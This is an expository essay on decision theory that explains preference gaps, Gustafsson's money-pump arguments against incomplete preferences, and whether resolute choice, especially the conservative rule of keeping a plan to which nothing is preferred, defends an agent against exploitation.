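# Resolute choice and keeping to a plan as a defence of incomplete preferences

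## Preference gaps and how they can be exploited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard account of rational preference is expected utility theory, on which an agent ranks its options as if each had a number, with higher numbers being better. One axiom of the theory is completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences violates this axiom because, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Sartre's case of choosing between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country is a famous example, and choosing between two careers is a more ordinary one.

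A well-known argument that incomplete preferences are irrational uses a money pump. This is a sequence of choices, known to the agent in advance, in which its own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. One defence, called resolute choice, is that the agent can choose a plan at the outset and keep to it, even where a gap in its preferences would permit it to leave the plan. How much this defence achieves depends on exactly how the money pump works, and it has to answer the version that Gustafsson (2022) built against incomplete preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

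### Preference, indifference and gaps

Suppose an academic has two job offers, a teaching post (A) and a research post (B). She has thought about both at length and prefers neither to the other, but she would not call it a tie.

To make that last clause precise, start from a single relation. Write X ≿ Y when she finds X at least as preferable as Y. Then:

- she prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not;
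- she is indifferent between them, X ∼ Y, when both hold;
- she has a preference gap between them, X ∥ Y, when neither holds.

Completeness rules out preference gaps but allows indifference. The two are easy to distinguish in theory but look much the same in practice, since in both cases the agent has no preference either way. Gustafsson remarks that one could take an agent who satisfies expected utility theory, relabel every indifference as a gap, and get an agent no easier to exploit than before. The axiom has practical content only if gaps and indifference differ in some way that affects choice.

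Indifference and preference gaps differ in how they respond to small losses. A souring of an option is a version of it that is certainly worse in something the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If the academic cares about money, the teaching post minus $100 is a souring of the teaching post. If she doesn't, the post would have to be soured in some other way. If she were indifferent between the teaching post and the research post, taking $100 off the teaching post should make her prefer the research post. But because she has a preference gap, she still has no preference between them when either post is soured by $100 or $200. She does care about money, since she prefers the teaching post to the same post minus $100, and prefers losing $100 from it to losing $200.

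This is why no single scale of numbers can represent her preferences. If each post had a score, the scores would have to be equal, because she prefers neither. A minus $100 would score lower than A, and so lower than B. She would then prefer B to A minus $100, but she doesn't. If one of the salaries were halved, she might well take the other post. But a preference gap only has to persist through some losses, and hers persists through a loss of $200.

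The argument against her will use a worsened version of each post, so it matters that her preference gap remains when either post is made worse. This is part of how her case is described. Gustafsson defends it more generally, as a requirement of rationality: if two options are so hard to compare that a loss on one side leaves the matter open, a loss on the other side should too. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and the argument would need a different decision tree for someone whose gap survived a loss on only one side.

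Philosophers often run the reasoning about small changes in reverse, as a test for gaps. If slightly improving one option does not settle the choice, they infer that the agent was never indifferent. This inference can fail when indifference does not carry over from pair to pair. Gustafsson, for another purpose, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. She is indifferent between one lump and two. If the cup with one lump is replaced by a cup with three, which she prefers to it, she is still indifferent between the new cup and the cup with two. The improvement has not settled the choice, yet she has no preference gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) shows that the small-improvement test is one of three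 related arguments, and derives the exact conditions of rationality under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. The academic's gap is unaffected by this problem because it is stipulated, not inferred from her behaviour.

Careers are a standard example in this literature. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers a person choosing between life as a clarinettist and life as a lawyer, whose preferences may be either incomplete or indeterminate, meaning that it is unsettled which preferences she has. The academic's preferences are incomplete, because it is definite that she finds neither post at least as preferable as the other.

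An agent has a preference gap between two options when they have compared them and ranked neither at least as high as the other. A comparison the agent has not yet made is not the same as a gap. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so an agent can have a preference without having made the comparison, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored every sum.

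### Plans, good and bad

The first published money pump was also about academic posts. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes described it in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it as a scene in a dean's office. A candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays so much more, so he slips the dean $20 to switch. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and pays another $20. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and pays $20 again. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer him another trade.

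The candidate's preferences are cyclic, which is a different fault from having a gap, if a gap is a fault. He takes each trade as if it were the last. Had he known the whole sequence, he could have reasoned backwards from the final trade and stopped after the first swap, with the $6,000 post in hand. Predicting one's later choices and using the prediction to choose now is called sophisticated choice. A money pump that works only on people who fail to look ahead, or who know less than the exploiter, proves little about their preferences. It does not matter how rarely anyone would meet a money pump, because its purpose is to expose a fault in preferences.

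A decision tree shows the choices the agent knows she may face, in order, and the outcome at the end of each path. Each point of choice is a node. A plan specifies what to choose at every node she may reach while following it. The trees that matter here contain no chance events, so each plan leads to exactly one outcome, and she can compare plans by comparing their outcomes.

A plan or option is maximal when the agent prefers no available alternative to it, and several can be maximal at once. A plan is dominated when it leads to an outcome she likes less than the outcome of another plan available at the start.

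When the academic can choose among A, B and A minus $100, both A and B are maximal, because she prefers no other option to either. A minus $100 is not maximal, but only because she prefers A to it. She does not prefer B to it, since the preference gap between the two posts persists despite the $100 loss. If A is no longer available, A minus $100 becomes maximal, and she has no more reason to avoid it than to avoid B. Any exploitation of her preference gap therefore works by making A unavailable and then offering her A minus $100.

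### A pump that does not force the loss

The simplest attempt is what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. The academic already has the teaching post (A). At node 1 she can keep it and stop, or go on to node 2, where she can have the research post (B) or the teaching post minus $100. She knows all this before she starts. Her three possible plans lead to A, B and A minus $100.

At node 2, considered by itself, the options are B and A minus $100. She has a preference gap between them, so neither choice looks irrational. At node 1, she can have A or go on to a node where B is available. She does not prefer A to B, so going on looks permissible as well. But if she goes on and then takes the teaching post minus $100, she has paid $100 for a post that she could have kept for nothing. She has followed a dominated plan, even though she never chose something less preferred than what was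 then in front of her.

This is uncomfortable, but it falls short of exploitation, because her preferences don't require her to take the losing path. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. At node 2 she may just as well choose the research post, and then the exploiter has exchanged one post for another and collected nothing.

She need not rely on choosing well at node 2. Looking ahead from node 1, she sees that going on might leave her with B, which she does not prefer to A, or with A minus $100, which is worse than A. A cautious agent therefore keeps the teaching post at node 1. Roughly, her rule is to avoid a branch that might leave her with something worse than the other branch offers and could not leave her with anything better. Gustafsson argues from further principles that rationality requires this sort of precaution. Even if that argument fails, the rule is sensible and defeats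 the single-souring pump.

A decision tree from Hammond shows that caution does not always prevent exploitation. Whichever way the academic goes at the first node, she reaches a second node where it is not irrational to pay for something she could have had for free. Both branches carry the same kind of risk, so caution gives her no reason to choose one over the other. Even so, the exploiter is again not assured of a profit, since he may only end up swapping posts with her.

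### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's own tree does force the loss, because the agent's caution leads her into it. The academic again starts with the teaching post. This time an exploiter has four offers for her, and she knows all of them in advance. The exploiter makes them one at a time and stops once she accepts one.

| Node | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $100 | go on to node 2 |
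| 2 | A minus $200 | go on to node 3 |
| 3 | B | go on to node 4 |
| 4 | B minus $100 | A |

At nodes 1 and 2 the agent can pay the exploiter to go away, first for $100 and then for $200. At node 3 she can exchange the teaching post for the research post, and at node 4 she can make the same exchange on worse terms. If she declines all four offers, she keeps the teaching post and pays nothing. Of her five plans, the one that ends with A and the one that ends with B are maximal, and the other three are dominated.

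A forward-looking agent reasons backward from the end. At node 4 she would choose between the research post minus $100 and the teaching post. She has a preference gap between them, so she might choose either.

At node 3 she can take the research post. If she declines, she will get either the teaching post, which she does not prefer to the research post, or the research post minus $100, which is worse. Being cautious, she takes the research post.

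She predicts that she will stop at node 3 if she goes on, so node 2 is now a choice between the teaching post minus $200 and the research post. She also has a preference gap between these two, so she might choose either.

That leaves node 1, where she can pay $100 and keep the teaching post. If she declines, she will end up with either the research post, which she does not prefer to the teaching post minus $100, or the teaching post minus $200, which is worse. Declining could leave her with something worse but not with anything she prefers, so she pays the $100.

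She has paid $100 for the teaching post, which was hers at the start and would have stayed hers had she declined everything. The exploiter's profit no longer depends on luck, because she accepts the first offer and he gives up nothing in return. Being careful could protect the agent in the single-souring pump, but in this tree it is why the agent pays. She gives up $100 now because she predicts that she would otherwise be willing to lose $200 later. The research post at node 3 makes this payment seem worthwhile. Her caution there leads her to predict that she won't end up with the free teaching post, which leaves nothing beyond node 2 that she prefers to the teaching post minus $200.

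A familiar objection to this kind of reasoning is that the agent, working backwards, assumes she will be rational at nodes she could reach only by being irrational. For instance, she would reach node 4 only by turning down the research post at node 3, which violates caution, so it is unclear why she should expect to choose rationally there. Gustafsson rebuilds the argument by assuming only that she stays rational, and keeps trusting her own rationality, at nodes she can reach without making an irrational choice. The conclusion then follows in three steps, each of which refutes a supposition.

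1. Suppose that she can reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. At node 4 she might choose either option, so it is irrational to go on at node 3. But then she cannot reach node 4 without an irrational choice after all.
2. Suppose that she can reach nodes 2 and 3 in this way. The mistake on the road to node 4 must then lie in going on at node 3, so she would take the research post there. At node 2 she might choose either option, which makes it irrational to go on at node 1. This contradicts the supposition.
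3. Suppose that she can at least reach node 2. Then the mistake must lie in going on from node 2, so she would accept the $200 loss there. At node 1 she is therefore choosing between losing $100 and losing $200, and going on is irrational.

So a rational agent with these preferences pays at node 1 and never reaches node 2. The payment need not be small. Gustafsson notes that if the agent's preference gaps survive small differences in money, the exploiter can set up many copies of the scheme in a row, each with a smaller payment than the last, and begin by asking for a large sum to spare her the whole series.

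### Separability

This argument is valid, but it rests on many premises. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. Gustafsson lists ten for this argument. They include the claims that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, that rationality never depends on which situation one faces, and that a gap that persists despite losses on one side also persists despite losses on the other.

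The principle that matters most for plan-keeping is separability, according to which the rational status of the options at a node depends only on the parts of the tree still reachable from it. The options the agent passed up earlier and her original intentions make no difference to which of the remaining options she may rationally choose. Gustafsson calls his version Decision-Tree Separability and assumes it until late in the book, where he defends it against resolute choice.

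There is a good case for ignoring options that are no longer available. Finishing a dull meal because you have paid for it does not make things better, which is why economists teach students to ignore sunk costs. When the academic reaches node 4, she can no longer get the full research post. On this view, it is hard to see why having once had that chance should affect whether she may now take the research post minus $100. She has a preference gap between that option and the teaching post, so she may choose either.

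The academic's backward reasoning depends on separability. She pays at node 1 because she fears two things she might do later. At node 4 she might take the research post minus $100, just after turning down the post at its full salary. At node 2 she might lose $200, just after refusing to lose $100. Each would be a plain mistake if she judged it together with the choice before it. But separability requires her to judge each by itself, as a choice across a preference gap, so she cannot rule it out.

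At node 4, an agent who keeps to a plan considers what she decided at node 1 as well as the remaining part of the tree. Suppose she decided at node 1 to decline all four offers, and that this decision can properly count when she reaches the last one. She can now predict that she will keep the teaching post at node 4, so she no longer has any reason to expect a loss from declining the research post at node 3. The rest of the reasoning to the $100 payment followed from that expected loss.

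## What resolute choice is

The academic's plan to decline all four offers protects her only if having adopted it can affect what she does when the last offer comes. Resolute choice is the theory of how it could. It was developed mostly for agents who violate an axiom of expected utility theory other than completeness, and it is easiest to understand through an example of one of those agents, whose preferences are complete.

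### Four ways of choosing over time

Suppose a man holds a raffle ticket that pays $2,500 if a ball drawn from a hundred is numbered 33 or lower. Before the draw, the organiser offers to swap it for one that pays $2,401 if the number is 34 or lower and $1 otherwise. If he declines, she draws a ball and tells him only whether the number is above 34. If it is, he gets nothing. If it isn't, she offers him $2,400 in cash for his ticket.

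He knows all this beforehand. Before the draw, he prefers a 0.33 chance of $2,500 to a 0.34 chance of $2,400, and the extra dollar in the organiser's ticket doesn't change his mind. But once he knows that the number is 34 or lower, his ticket gives him a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and he prefers $2,400 for certain. Apart from the raffle, Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* takes this example from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the original. It is closely related to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which most people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory.

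The conflict takes two lines to show. Write u(x) for the value he puts on $x. If he prefers $2,400 for certain to the 33/34 chance of $2,500, then on expected utility theory

u(2,400) > 33/34 · u(2,500) + 1/34 · u(0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66 · u(0) gives

0.34 · u(2,400) + 0.66 · u(0) > 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.67 · u(0).

So he should also prefer the 0.34 chance of $2,400 before the draw, but he doesn't. This violates the independence axiom, which requires an agent who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing. In the raffle, that is a 0.66 chance of winning nothing.

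He has three plans. He can keep his ticket to the end, which he likes best at the start. He can exchange it before the draw, or he can wait and sell it for cash, which he likes least because the exchange would have paid him a dollar more whatever ball came up. The plan he ends up following depends on how he makes choices over time.

| Way of choosing | Exchange before the draw | Cash offer after the draw | Overall prospect |
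|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | declines | accepts | 0.34 chance of $2,400 |
| Naive | declines | accepts | 0.34 chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | accepts | does not arise | 0.34 chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | declines | declines | 0.33 chance of $2,500 |

A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one he will ever make. He prefers the ticket he holds to the organiser's, so he declines the exchange. After the draw he prefers the cash to the ticket, so he sells.

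A naive agent looks at all the plans at the start and sets out on the best one, without asking whether he will see it through. In the raffle he plans to keep his ticket but, like the myopic agent, ends up selling it. The two agents choose differently if the man starts with a different ticket. Suppose it pays $2,400 on numbers up to 34, and the organiser's late offer is to swap the $2,400 for a 33/34 chance of $2,500. The myopic agent takes the extra dollar before the draw, since that is plainly better than what he has. The naive agent turns the dollar down because he means to take the swap later, but when the swap is offered he no longer wants it. Gustafsson distinguishes the two agents, whereas Lotito uses "myopic" for the agent Gustafsson calls naive.

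A sophisticated agent predicts that he would sell after the draw, so he cannot count on himself to keep the ticket to the end. Of the two plans that remain, exchanging now is better by a dollar. He loses nothing to the organiser, but he gives up the plan he likes best.

A resolute agent adopts a plan to keep his ticket and declines the $2,400 when it is offered. He declines because of the plan, and would have taken the money if he had faced the same choice without one.

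### McClennen's conditions

The main statement of this theory is McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. His strategy is to break the standard view of choice over time into several conditions, each of which looks plausible, and to ask which of them an agent could reasonably give up. Lotito sets out four:

- Simple reduction: when the only choice comes at the start and chance does the rest, the agent ranks plans by ranking the prospects they lead to.
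- Coincidence of normal and extensive form: it makes no difference whether the agent picks a whole plan in one go, with a machine to carry it out, or has to make each choice as it comes.
- Dynamic consistency: the ways of continuing that the agent accepts at a later node are the same ones that were part of the plans she accepted at the start.
- Separability, already familiar from the academic's case: the agent treats a later node as if it were the start of a new decision tree.

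The man with the raffle ticket cannot satisfy all four conditions. If a machine could carry out his plan, simple reduction would require him to choose to keep the ticket, since he prefers that prospect. Coincidence requires him to judge the same without the machine. Dynamic consistency then requires him to still favour keeping the ticket when the organiser offers him cash. But separability requires him to treat the offer as a fresh choice between $2,400 and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and in a fresh choice he takes the cash.

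Each way of choosing drops a different condition. The naive agent drops dynamic consistency, because he abandons a plan he accepted. The sophisticated agent drops coincidence, because he would give the machine a plan that he won't adopt without it. The resolute agent drops separability. An expected utility agent can keep all four conditions. McClennen derives the independence axiom, and the axiom that preferences form an ordering, from conditions of this kind. An agent who rejects either axiom therefore has to give up at least one condition, but which one is open to argument. McClennen concludes that the theory of rational choice settles less than many people suppose.

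### The pragmatic argument

McClennen gives up separability on pragmatic grounds. He judges a way of choosing by how well agents who use it do by their own standards, and agents who keep separability can do worse. The resolute ticket-holder gets the plan he likes best, while the sophisticated one settles for his second-best plan only because he can't rely on himself to carry out the best one.

In a later article, *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen describes his book's thesis as a claim that rational agents can coordinate with their own future selves through plans they have deliberately adopted. He compares this with cooperation between people. On the standard theory, people can coordinate only if some system enforces the agreement, and because enforcement uses scarce resources, they can reach only a second-best outcome. McClennen thinks rational people who know each other to be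 rational might do better.

The comparison also suggests why the later self should go along with a plan it would rather leave. According to Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, McClennen thinks that resoluteness is feasible when the earlier and later selves can both expect to gain from it. The selves see that they will lose something if each follows its own preference, so they align their choices. His account requires only that the selves share enough interests, without assuming a single continuing self behind them.

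The raffle is an awkward case for this argument. If the number is 34 or lower, the resolute man has a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but he would rather have the $2,401 that he would have had if he had been sophisticated. If the number is above 34, he has nothing, whereas a sophisticated man would have $1. So whatever the organiser tells him after the draw, he will wish that he had made the exchange. The resolute plan is better only by the preferences he had before the draw, and his later self gains nothing from it. An argument against separability can't rely on the claim that the later self should adopt the earlier self's point of view, because anyone who accepts separability denies that claim.

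According to the philosopher Adrian Piper in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen justifies keeping a resolve when the earlier and later selves both see the disadvantages of breaking it, or when both would rather keep it than be in conflict with themselves. She argues that his theory recommends keeping resolves even when neither is true. On her reading, this makes it a law of rationality in something like Kant's sense rather than a pragmatic theory, a conclusion McClennen resists.

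There is also some doubt about whether people can be resolute. Etchart-Vincent reports that the few experiments available to her found that people mostly conform to separability and violate dynamic consistency. She also describes an explanation, from the psychologist George Ainslie and others, of how resoluteness could work. People make private rules, and each violation sets a precedent that makes the next one easier, so each temptation puts the whole rule at stake. This explains a good deal about drinking and dieting, but less about the raffle, where the man faces only one temptation and no later choice depends on how he handles it.

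### Machina and Rabinowicz

The economist Mark Machina reached a similar position in 1989 by a different route. He too rejects separability, or something very close to it, which he calls consequentialism (the word has another meaning in ethics). Lotito explains how this works. When the organiser offers cash, the man has already run a 0.66 risk of getting nothing. Machina thinks this risk still counts, as something the man has borne, and so includes it in both options. Selling then amounts to a 0.34 chance of $2,400, and keeping the ticket to a 0.33 chance of $2,500. The man compared these same prospects at the start, so he ranks them as he did then and keeps the ticket.

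Machina's agent and McClennen's make the same choices, and Lotito treats them as the same. But Machina's agent, as Etchart-Vincent notes, needs no strength of will to keep to the plan. His preferences at the later node already depend on the risks he has borne, so he prefers to carry on.

In Machina's best-known illustration, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to one of them. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin asks for another toss, arguing that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. It seems quite rational for her to take the earlier toss into account.

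Gustafsson agrees that she is rational but explains it differently. She cares about fairness, so Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail's getting it without one. Once fairness is part of the outcome, she can ignore the parts of the tree that are no longer available. In the raffle, by contrast, getting the $2,400 is the same outcome whether or not the man ran a risk to get it, unless he cares about that too.

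In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) defends wise choice against both McClennen and Machina. He thinks sophisticated agents are wrong to accept separability, and resolute agents are wrong to accept what he calls reduction to normal form, the idea that a problem has the same solution whether its choices are made one after another or all at once. A wise agent rejects both conditions.

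A wise agent reasons backwards like a sophisticated one but makes different predictions. Rabinowicz (2020) explains in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* that she predicts her choice at a later node by asking what she prefers on the supposition that she has reached it, with that history and that plan. She doesn't assume that she will choose as her present preferences would have her choose in a fresh decision. A wise ticket-holder, for example, asks whether he would still want to keep the ticket if he had planned to keep it and heard that the number is 34 or lower. If so, he declines the exchange; if not, he makes it, as a sophisticated agent would. A wise agent therefore never relies on a plan that she expects to abandon. Rabinowicz grants that redescribing the decision problem can turn wise choice back into sophisticated choice, though he thinks that this has drawbacks and limits.

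### The Upfront Money Pump

The candidate in the dean's office, with his cyclic preferences, gives McClennen a better case than the raffle does. Call the full professorship A, the associate one B and the assistant one C, so that he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz built a scheme for him, the Upfront Money Pump, in which looking ahead doesn't help. The candidate holds A, and he knows in advance that the dean will make these offers:

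| Node | If he accepts | If he declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $20 | go on to node 2 |
| 2 | B | go on to node 3 |
| 3 | C | A |

At node 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So at node 2 he is really choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At node 1 he is choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays. He could have had A for nothing by declining all three offers.

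A resolute candidate can plan to decline everything and keep A. This time the plan also looks good to his later self, at least by one comparison, because at node 3 he has the full professorship for free, and without the plan he would have had it minus $20. But the plan requires him to turn down C at node 3, even though he prefers C to A.

Whichever outcome the candidate plans for, he will at some point have to turn down something he prefers to it. None of his plans is best, since for each outcome there is another he prefers. Gustafsson suggests excluding an option in such cases only if some rival is preferred both to it and to every option it is preferred to. This excludes A minus $20 and leaves A, B and C. If the candidate plans for C, he has to turn down B at node 2, though he prefers B to C. If he plans for B, he has to turn down A minus $20 at node 1, though he prefers that to B.

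### Six ways of being resolute

So far "resolute" has meant only that the agent follows a plan where he would otherwise have chosen differently. That leaves open what goes on in him when he does it. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature:

- On the counter-preferential form, he follows the plan even if he prefers not to.
- On the revision form, adopting the plan changes his preferences, so that he prefers to follow it at every later node.
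- On the constraint form, adopting the plan makes him unable to leave it.
- On the second-order form, his preferences between the options stay as they were, but he also has a preference for being steadfast, which moves him to follow the plan.
- On the fine-grained form, he cares about whether he keeps to the plan, so that keeping to it or leaving it becomes part of the outcome.
- On the conservative form, he follows the plan as long as he does not prefer to leave it.

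Writers on resolute choice describe different forms of it. Lotito's resolute agent makes a choice he disprefers, which is the counter-preferential form. Rabinowicz's 1995 article describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the plan, which is closer to the revision form. Gustafsson discusses Machina's mother example under the fine-grained form. An objection to one form may well not apply to the others.

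### Choosing against one's preference

In the counter-preferential form, the candidate reaches node 3 and prefers the assistant professorship, but keeps the full professorship because that was the plan. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. A complete description of the outcomes includes everything the candidate cares about, so his preference for the assistant professorship already takes into account whatever he thinks about plans. If he still keeps the full professorship, he acts against his own all-things-considered preference.

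The natural reply is that keeping to the plan serves his preferences, since it gets him the full professorship for nothing and he would otherwise have paid $20 for it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason for adopting the plan at node 1, but that it no longer holds at node 3. By then the candidate can no longer end up paying the $20. His alternative to A is now C, and he prefers C.

Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Etchart-Vincent mentions as a standard problem for resolute choice, involves the same gap between adopting a plan and carrying it out. Someone will pay you a large sum if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you get the money for the intention alone. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have the money, you seem to have no reason to drink.

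A stronger reply draws on a proposal by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, which Gustafsson discusses. Thoma distinguishes two standards of instrumental rationality. The first requires an agent to bring about, at each moment, the prospect she then most prefers. The second requires her to do well by her preferences over the prospects that were open at the start. Backward reasoning relies on the first standard, and the complaint that the agent should have done better overall relies on the second. If neither standard supports both the reasoning and the complaint, one cannot simply combine the two to show that the agent is irrational. Gustafsson replies that an expected utility agent can always meet both standards. If some other preferences force a person to violate one of them, he takes that as evidence against those preferences.

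This reply persuades only someone who already thinks that both standards are binding, and Thoma's point was that this needs an argument. But her proposal helps some agents more than others. The man with the raffle ticket has a best plan at the start, so he should keep his ticket if he is to do well by his initial preferences. The candidate's preferences form a cycle from the start, so he has no best plan, and neither standard requires him to keep A rather than B or C.

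*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends the ticket-holder without relying on resoluteness as such. An agent may value an uncertain prospect only for its possible outcomes, or her attitude to the prospect may be one of her ends in its own right. In the second case, the paper argues, the fact that she ends up badly off doesn't show that her choices over time are irrational. This is a serious defence of Allais preferences, but it does not carry over directly to the candidate or the academic, whose decision trees contain no chance events.

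### Caring about the plan

The second-order form is meant to avoid the charge that the agent acts against his preferences. The candidate still prefers C to A, but he also has a preference about what kind of chooser to be, and this outweighs his other preferences. He might want to be steadfast, or not to let anyone exploit him.

Gustafsson objects that such a preference belongs with the rest, because the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences. If the candidate cares about honouring his commitments, that should already show in how he ranks keeping A as planned against taking C and breaking the plan. The original problem remains if the wish to be steadfast is treated as a different kind of attitude, one that governs which preferences to act on and is not itself a preference between outcomes. If the wish counts towards what the candidate prefers overall, he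 doesn't need a second order, and if it doesn't, he is again acting against his overall preference.

The fine-grained form describes the options at node 3 as keeping A as planned and taking C in breach of the plan. The candidate can prefer C to A, considered apart from any plan, and still prefer keeping A as planned to taking C in breach of the plan. He then does what he prefers, so the objection to the counter-preferential form no longer applies. It also becomes doubtful whether the dean can set up the pump, because the outcomes now include information about the tree in which they occur.

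This is more promising, but it could justify too much. If agents could distinguish outcomes however they liked, one could defend any sequence of choices by saying that the agent cared about some detail of how it came about, and no requirement of rationality could rule anything out. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The question is then whether an agent may rationally care, for its own sake, about having kept to a plan.

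Gustafsson argues that the candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at node 3, and that having once decided on it gives him no further reason to follow it. Even when he adopted the plan, the candidate preferred C to A. Leaving the plan aside, he has always wanted to take C if he reached node 3.

The candidate could instead care about not being money pumped. Gustafsson first considers this in the dean's original scheme, where the candidate can eventually pay to get his first contract back. If he refuses because he could have kept it for free, he commits the sunk cost fallacy, since that opportunity is gone. He should want the full professorship back if it is worth the price to him now.

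In the Upfront Money Pump, the defender can say that the candidate has lost nothing yet when he refuses to pay at node 1. Gustafsson replies that if the candidate refuses, the dean can no longer exploit him, so his dislike of exploitation has no effect at nodes 2 and 3. He would take C at node 3, and so would take B at node 2. At node 1 he can therefore foresee that he won't get A for free. His choice is between A minus $20 and B, and apart from his dislike of exploitation he prefers A minus $20. Gustafsson concludes that the candidate should treat getting A for free as already lost, which leaves him no reason to object to paying.

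The argument is ingenious, but its last step will not convince everyone. The dean is still about to take $20 from the candidate for something the candidate already has. The candidate may well mind that, and minding is not obviously irrational even though his own later preferences are part of the cause. If he minds enough, he declines at node 1 and ends up with B, so his dislike of exploitation saves him from the pump but doesn't get him A.

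Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. He needs some restriction, for the reason already given. But a defender of the fine-grained form can accept that and still ask why a concern for keeping to one's plans should be ruled out. Gustafsson allows Machina's mother to care whether a child got a treat fairly. People also care about finishing what they set out to do, and about being someone who sticks to their decisions. To rule out these concerns, one has to show that they are more like resenting a sunk cost than like caring about fairness. Gustafsson's argument about the lapsed reasons gives some support to the comparison with sunk costs, but someone who values steadiness for its own sake was never relying on those reasons.

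Even if such a concern is rational, it is a limited defence of cyclic preferences. It protects only candidates who have it, and only if it outweighs their preference for C, which pays $1,000 more than A. A candidate with the same cycle who doesn't care about steadiness would still pay the dean. The money-pump argument would then work against only some agents with cyclic preferences, but the cycle would still be at fault.

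The academic's position at her last node is different. She has a preference gap between the teaching post and the research post minus $100, so she has no preference for leaving the plan that would need to be outweighed. The conservative form of resolute choice was made for this situation.

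## Keeping a plan to which nothing is preferred

Under the conservative rule, an agent who has adopted a plan follows it as long as she does not prefer to leave it. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach. He traces it to two pages of the 1995 article in which Rabinowicz set out wise choice, and mentions a similar idea in the work of the game theorist Joseph Greenberg. He is unsure how much Rabinowicz meant to claim, since Rabinowicz may not have thought it irrational to break the rule. Rabinowicz stresses that an agent can rationally expect to follow it at nodes she has not reached yet.

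The rule does not help the candidate in the dean's office, who prefers to leave his plan when the assistant professorship comes up, or the man with the raffle ticket, who prefers the cash. The academic never comes to prefer leaving her plan, provided she starts with the right one.

### Two plans that cost nothing

In the Precaution Money Pump, the exploiter offers the academic the teaching post (A) minus $100, then A minus $200, then the research post (B), then B minus $100. Her two maximal plans are to decline all four offers and keep A, or to decline the first two and take B. The table shows what she would get by leaving each plan and how she compares it with what the plan gives her.

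| Node | Leaving the plan to end with A | Leaving the plan to end with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $100; she prefers A | A minus $100; gap |
| 2 | A minus $200; she prefers A | A minus $200; gap |
| 3 | B; gap | A (gap) or B minus $100 (she prefers B) |
| 4 | B minus $100; gap | does not arise |

She never prefers to leave, so the conservative rule keeps her on either plan to the end. If she planned for A, she turns the exploiter away four times and keeps her post at full salary. If she planned for B, she swaps one post for the other and the exploiter collects nothing.

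She still has to settle on one of the two plans, and her preferences do not determine which. Some philosophers would say that she picks a plan rather than chooses it, but Gustafsson sets this distinction aside because it makes no difference to the argument. Whichever plan she picks, she gives up nothing that she prefers to it.

A plan to end with B minus $100 requires the same choices at nodes 1 and 2 as the plan for B. At node 3 she could take B at full salary, which she prefers, so the rule no longer requires her to keep to the plan. The plan harms her only if she overlooks this option and goes on to node 4. B is then no longer available, and she prefers nothing on offer to B minus $100, so the rule would require her to complete the plan. Her protection therefore comes from combining the rule with a plan that was maximal when she adopted it.

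### How this affects the exploiter's argument

The academic paid at node 1 because she could not rule out taking a bad offer later. Suppose she has planned to end with A and can count on herself to follow the conservative rule. Declining at node 3 then leads to A, with no risk of B minus $100, and declining at node 2 also leads to A. So at node 1 she compares A minus $100 with A and declines.

According to Rabinowicz (1995), sophisticated agents count a plan as feasible if backward reasoning supports it at every later node once the agent has begun it, so that she would carry it out if she chose it. With a preference gap, backward reasoning can allow a plan without showing that the agent would carry it out. Backward reasoning from node 4 rules out neither keeping A nor leaving the plan, so the academic cannot infer that she would finish. The conservative rule allows her to infer that she would.

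Gustafsson argues that she must still be cautious, and his argument shows where the rule would have to make a difference. In the simpler tree, she can keep A or go on to a choice between B and A minus $100. If she goes on and then takes A minus $100, he reasons, the two choices together are irrational. When a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences are not at fault, at least one choice in it must be irrational. By separability, the later choice was not irrational, because she has a preferential gap between B and A minus $100, so the earlier one was. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later does, so going on is irrational even for someone who would have taken B.

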